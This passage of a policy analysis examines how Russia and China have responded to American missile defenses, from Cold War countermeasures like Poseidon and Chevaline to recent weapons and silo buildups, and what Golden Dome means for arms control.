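The owner's caution might also disappear in a severe crisis, when its leaders believed that war was coming anyway. Suppose the rival has 1,000 warheads, and the shield can stop 50 but has only an even chance of working. If the owner waits and the rival fires everything, about 975 arrive on average. If the owner strikes first and 50 survive, about 25 arrive on average. Most of this powerful incentive to attack comes from the vulnerability of the rival's weapons, because striking first would reduce the number from 1,000 to 50 even without a shield.

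Kent and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about offensive forces, finding that the types of weapons and how countries deployed them affected stability more than their numbers did. Kent therefore wanted leaders to see it as stabilizing when a rival sent submarines to sea or dispersed its mobile missiles early in a crisis. Such moves leave the other side with less to gain by striking first, although most people regard them as preparations for war.

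## Observed behavior: how rivals have answered missile defenses

In some of the strategic models, a country attacks before its rival's missile shield is finished if it expects to lose its ability to retaliate. No nuclear power has done that. Since the 1960s, governments that feared a missile defense have instead built weapons to get past it, sometimes at great expense and against defenses that could stop very little.

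### Answers to the Moscow defense

In the 1960s, the Soviet Union began building a missile defense around Moscow. By the early 1970s it had 64 interceptors, each with a nuclear warhead that only had to explode near its target. A discussion published by the British Academy describes the Polaris A3, a missile carried by American and British submarines, as vulnerable to such explosions in space. Each A3 had three warheads that fell close together on the same target, so one interceptor might have destroyed all three.

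The United States answered with Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile whose warheads could fly to separate targets. (It is unrelated to the Russian torpedo of the same name.) A submarine with 16 Poseidons, typically carrying ten warheads each, could release 160 warheads, two and a half times the number of interceptors around Moscow.

The first American missiles with multiple warheads entered service in 1970. Two years later the ABM Treaty capped Moscow's missile defense, but the United States kept adding warheads, and its total number of long-range warheads more than doubled over the decade. Multiple warheads were also a cheap way to cover more targets, so planners had reason to want them even without a Soviet defense. The Soviet Union soon deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles, and silos on both sides became more vulnerable to attack.

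Britain kept Polaris and tried to make it harder to intercept. Its Chevaline program replaced each missile's three warheads with two tougher ones and a set of decoys. According to *Britain and the Chevaline Project*, secret debates about improving Polaris began in the late 1960s. The government announced Chevaline only in 1980 and deployed it in 1982. In Hansard's *HC Deb 28 October 1980 vol 991 cc185-8* (1980), Defence Secretary Francis Pym put the total cost at about £1 billion. That was six times the annual cost of running the Polaris force and about a fifth of the expected price of its replacement, Trident.

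Moscow's missile defense, with 64 interceptors, was a much bigger problem for Britain than for the United States. Britain could count on having only one missile submarine at sea, with 16 missiles, so the Soviet Union could have fired four interceptors at each missile. The interceptors would have made little difference against thousands of American warheads.

Britain needed Chevaline only if it had to be able to destroy Moscow by itself. In a document published by the National Security Archive, an aide to Henry Kissinger wrote that the British wanted to be sure of penetrating Moscow's defenses in an "extreme 'go it alone scenario'". Some ministers doubted that this was essential. According to *Unacceptable Damage* (2021), a campaign group's study, officials kept a report on the question from two of these ministers for six months in 1978 because they feared the two would use it against Chevaline.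 One of them, Foreign Secretary David Owen, proposed the ability to kill a million people as the standard instead. Britain could probably have met that standard by aiming at cities that Moscow's defenses did not cover.

### Russia since 2002

Russia's newer weapons partly grew out of Soviet plans to defeat Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. Soviet engineers flew a gliding warhead in 1990 that led to Avangard, which entered service in 2019, 17 years after the United States left the ABM Treaty. In 2018, President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons that he said could overcome even the most advanced Western defenses.

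| Weapon | What it is | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard | A hypersonic glider launched by an old ICBM | In service on about 12 missiles |
| Sarmat | A heavy ICBM with up to ten warheads | Two confirmed successful tests; possibly loaded in a silo |
| Burevestnik | A nuclear-powered cruise missile | In testing; launch site unfinished in March |
| Poseidon | A nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead | In testing; not thought to be operational in March |

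Russia's Sarmat heavy missile was due in 2018. *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang, 2026) reports successful flights in April 2022 and May 2026, with at least three failures in between. The Soviet Union successfully tested the Voevoda, the missile Sarmat replaces, 20 times before deploying it, according to *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM* (Arms Control Today). After the May 2026 test, Putin said Sarmat would enter service by the end of the year (Associated Press, *Putin hails Russia's test launch of a new ballistic missile*, 2026).

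Russia may already have put its "Satan II" missile into service. *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) describes an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies of a June image from the Uzhur missile base in Siberia. The image shows a loading vehicle with its platform raised and empty beside a silo, and a crane of a type Russia has used to install warheads. These are signs that crews had loaded a missile, but the missile itself isn't visible.

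The other two weapons have also progressed slowly. Burevestnik has failed nearly a dozen tests, and an attempt to recover one of the missiles from the sea killed seven people. By March 2026, Russia had finished only four of nine suspected launcher garages at the missile's likely base. Russia tested Poseidon in October 2025 and plans to deliver it to the navy in 2027.

Kristensen and colleagues give several motives for Russia's modernization. Its leaders want to match the United States, maintain national prestige and make up for weak conventional forces. They have also long believed that American missile defense could one day threaten Russia's ability to retaliate.

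Sarmat is weak evidence for this last motive. Russia needed to replace the Voevoda, which it first deployed in 1988, and the new missile will probably carry about the same number of warheads. Its designers did consider missile defenses, and a Russian official quoted by Janes said its countermeasures would beat "existing and future missile defence systems". But Russia has not enlarged its ICBM force in response to American defenses. It has reduced the force for three decades and is replacing old missiles with fewer new ones.

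Poseidon and Burevestnik are harder to explain without missile defense. Both are slower than an ICBM and have taken years of difficult testing, so they would be of little military use to a government certain that its ballistic missiles would reach their targets. Prestige could explain some of the effort, because Putin has made these weapons symbols of Russian strength.

Russia has also worked on ways to attack satellites. It has deployed a laser called Peresvet with at least five divisions of mobile ICBMs, possibly to blind satellites that could track the missiles. In 2024, a Pentagon official said Russia was developing the ability to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. Such a weapon could help against space-based interceptors, but it would also threaten many other satellites, so it may not be a response to missile defense.

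### China since 2019

China's response has been much larger. In 2020, the Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate 620, and *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports the same estimate from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Since March 2020, China has been building 320 silos for solid-fuel ICBMs in three desert fields and 30 more for liquid-fuel missiles in the mountains.

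It isn't clear how much of this force is ready. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the desert silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. In 2024, dozens of silos at one field were under covers, probably while crews repaired faulty lids. US intelligence had blamed the faulty lids on corruption.

In July 2021, China tested a weapon that traveled partway into orbit, flew around the world and released a hypersonic glider. It covered about 40,000 km in more than 100 minutes and came close to its target. A weapon like this could approach the United States from the south, while American radars and interceptors are arranged mainly for missiles coming over the Arctic. *A Missile Defense Review for the United States* (Peters, 2025) says the Soviet Union pursued orbital bombardment in the 1960s mainly because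 it could overcome American missile defenses.

China also appears to be preparing to launch its missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them, a tactic its military calls an "early warning counterstrike". China had about five early-warning satellites by early 2025. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would arrive in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* describes a December 2024 test in which China launched several ICBMs in quick succession.

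These preparations don't prove that China has adopted a policy of launching on warning, because it could also use the same satellites and training to disperse its forces in a crisis. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) cautions that worst-case American predictions about China's policy are possible but not necessarily the most likely.

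If China launched on warning, its missiles would be much harder to stop. A first strike would hit empty silos, and the defense would face a large salvo from one area, the worst case for interceptors in orbit. But Chinese leaders would have only minutes to judge whether a warning was real, so a shield that led China to adopt this policy could make accidental war more likely even if the shield never worked.

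### How much did missile defense cause?

Golden Dome can't have started China's buildup, because China began building its desert silos almost five years before Trump's order. American missile defense also can't be the whole reason for the buildup, since the United States had 44 ground-based interceptors when the silo construction began.

Still, 44 interceptors could matter to a country with a small arsenal. Suppose China had 100 single-warhead missiles able to reach the United States, and an American first strike destroyed 90 of them. The United States could fire four interceptors at each of the remaining ten. If each interceptor had a 55 percent chance of hitting, there were no decoys, and interceptors failed independently, the United States would have about a 66 percent chance of stopping all ten. If China instead filled all 475 of its current ICBM launchers and the same share of missiles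 survived, about 47 would remain, and the 44 interceptors would stop only about 24.

Most of that improvement comes from more missiles surviving the first strike. China would therefore have had a strong reason to build silos even if the United States had no interceptors, and we can't tell from the missile counts alone how much of the buildup came from fear of a first strike and how much from fear of missile defenses.

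The location and design of the new silos suggest that Chinese planners worried about American attacks on their missiles. The silo fields are farther inland than nearly all of China's other ICBM bases and out of range of American conventional cruise missiles. The silos are about 3 km apart, so an attacker would probably need at least one warhead for each. The missiles reportedly going into them carry one warhead each. If China mainly wanted to beat interceptors, it could have concentrated on missiles with several warheads and many decoys, though it has also been adding some multiple-warhead missiles.

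Regional aims explain another part of the buildup. The Pentagon's count of launchers for the DF-26, a missile with a range of about 4,000 km, has grown from 18 to 300 since 2018. The DF-26 can reach Guam and India but not the American mainland, so homeland missile defense explains little of this growth. Most of these missiles probably have conventional roles, but Kristensen and colleagues estimate that they have about 100 nuclear warheads, a sixth of China's total.

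They conclude that no single cause explains the silos. The probable motives they list include surviving a first strike, overcoming missile defenses, keeping up with other countries' arsenals and gaining prestige. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) finds from Chinese sources that the size of the force has followed leaders' judgments about who China's main adversary is. On this account, missile defense matters because the United States is now that adversary, and its defenses are part of what China has to overcome.

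Supporters of Golden Dome argue that rivals would have built these weapons anyway. *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* (Obering, 2026) presents the program as a response to a buildup already under way. Obering, who directed the Missile Defense Agency from 2004 to 2009, thinks China wants to limit American power in Asia and threaten Taiwan. The buildup did begin before Golden Dome, which supports his account of that program. But his agency was installing interceptors before the buildup began, so earlier defenses could still be a cause.

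The National Institute for Public Policy, discussing China's progress in warhead technology since 1992, writes that it is "easy to win a race when only one party is racing". That progress is evidence that American restraint on nuclear warheads did not stop China from improving its own. It doesn't show what China would have done without American missile defenses, because the United States left the ABM Treaty and deployed interceptors during the same period.

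Peters rejects the claim that missile defenses cause rivals to build more missiles, and says recent defensive successes in Ukraine and the Middle East have proved the critics wrong. But those battles tested whether interceptors could hit missiles, not how Russia and China plan their arsenals. He also describes many of the rivals' new weapons as "optimized to overwhelm or evade U.S. missile defenses", which implies that the defenses influenced their design.

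The evidence that missile defense influenced rivals' arsenals is strongest for Russia's unusual weapons and China's orbital glider. The evidence that it determined their total number of warheads is much weaker. A larger shield could have more effect on warhead numbers, especially China's, because adding missiles would be a cheap response. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) estimates that an ICBM and its silo would cost Russia or China about $42 million. At that price, another 350 would cost about $15 billion, excluding warheads, which is less than the nearly $25 billion that Congress gave Golden Dome in July 2025.

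It is too early to measure how rivals have responded to Golden Dome. The Pentagon found that China's warhead production slowed in 2024, before Golden Dome existed, but still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

In May 2025, Russia and China jointly called the program "deeply destabilizing". Putin and Xi Jinping issued another statement in May 2026 that, according to Liang, repeated their concerns about American missile defense and interceptors in space. They also objected to long-range conventional weapons and to sharing nuclear weapons with allies. Both governments have an interest in blaming Washington for their own programs, so these statements are better evidence of what they want limited than of why they built particular weapons.

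### Weapons that avoid the shield

More ICBMs and better decoys would not help against a perfect ballistic missile defense, but some of the newer weapons would, because they never enter the region it covers.

| Weapon | Interceptors in orbit, during boost | Midcourse interceptors in space | Other ways to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ICBM | Can engage it | Can engage it | Terminal defenses |
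| Hypersonic glider | Can engage its rocket | Mostly flies below them | Terminal defenses, if fast enough |
| Orbital glide weapon | Can engage its rocket | May come from an unguarded direction | Terminal defenses, if fast enough |
| Cruise missile, including Burevestnik | Avoids them | Avoids them | Fighters, short-range defenses |
| Poseidon torpedo | Avoids them | Avoids them | Anti-submarine forces |

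Gliders and orbital weapons evade today's American defenses, but they might not evade a shield with interceptors in orbit. Both weapons need large rockets to launch, and Obering points out that a glider is vulnerable while its rocket is burning.

Even a perfect ballistic missile shield would not stop cruise missiles, which Russia can already launch from bombers, ships and submarines. Deaile's *Missile Defense Reimagined* cites General Glen VanHerck, then head of US Northern Command, who warned that the United States lacked enough fighters on constant alert to handle a massed attack. Trump's order covers cruise missiles, and AI might help to track them as they fly low over land and sea. But defending against them would still require a large network of sensors, aircraft and interceptors in addition to the one for ballistic missiles.

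Poseidon would also escape a perfect air defense. Russia plans three or four submarines able to carry it, and the first two can reportedly carry up to six of the torpedoes each. If the others can carry as many, the fleet could carry 18 to 24, enough to threaten most of America's largest coastal cities.

A first strike could destroy many of these weapons before Russia used them. The first two Poseidon submarines will share a home port in Kamchatka. Bombers on the ground are also exposed, as Ukraine showed in June 2025 when its drones destroyed seven of Russia's. Cruise missiles on submarines already at sea would be the hardest to destroy, but Russia would have to arm them with nuclear warheads before the attack.

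China has fewer alternatives to ballistic missiles than Russia does. The Pentagon suggested in 2023 that China was developing long-range cruise missiles, but nearly all the Chinese nuclear weapons able to reach the American mainland are ballistic missiles. A shield that stopped only ballistic missiles would therefore threaten China's deterrent more than Russia's.

### Limits on defenses after New START

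No treaty now limits the number of American or Russian missile defense interceptors. New START mainly capped offensive weapons. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe those caps for a year after the treaty expired, but warned that American preparations to put interceptors in orbit could undo the arrangement. The United States rejected the offer. Russia says it is still observing the caps, but the State Department judged that Russia's deployed warheads had "likely exceeded" them at the end of 2025.

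In 2008, Russia and China proposed a treaty banning weapons in space, which they revised in 2014. It is the main proposal that would restrict Golden Dome, because it would prohibit interceptors in orbit. The United States objected that the treaty would not stop countries from building ground-based anti-satellite weapons, which both Russia and China have tested.

An agreement among the United States, Russia and China looks unlikely soon. Brookings' *Putin just tested a new long-range missile. What does that mean?* notes that the three countries' arsenals are very different and that Beijing has repeatedly shown little interest in a treaty. Because its arsenal is much smaller, China has a reason to refuse equal restrictions on warheads unless it gets something in return, such as a limit on American interceptors.

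The US-China talks on AI in autumn 2026 do not appear to have addressed this. Axios reported in September that the two governments had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America. No written statement included the agreement. If it required a person to approve each shot, it would slow boost-phase interception, but it would not limit how many interceptors the United States could build.

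A future treaty could cap interceptors, as the ABM Treaty did, and inspectors could count silos and satellites. They would also have to count the kill vehicles on each interceptor, because 64 of the next American interceptors could engage far more than 64 objects. Software improvements would be even harder to limit, because a government could make every existing interceptor more effective without building anything an inspector could see.
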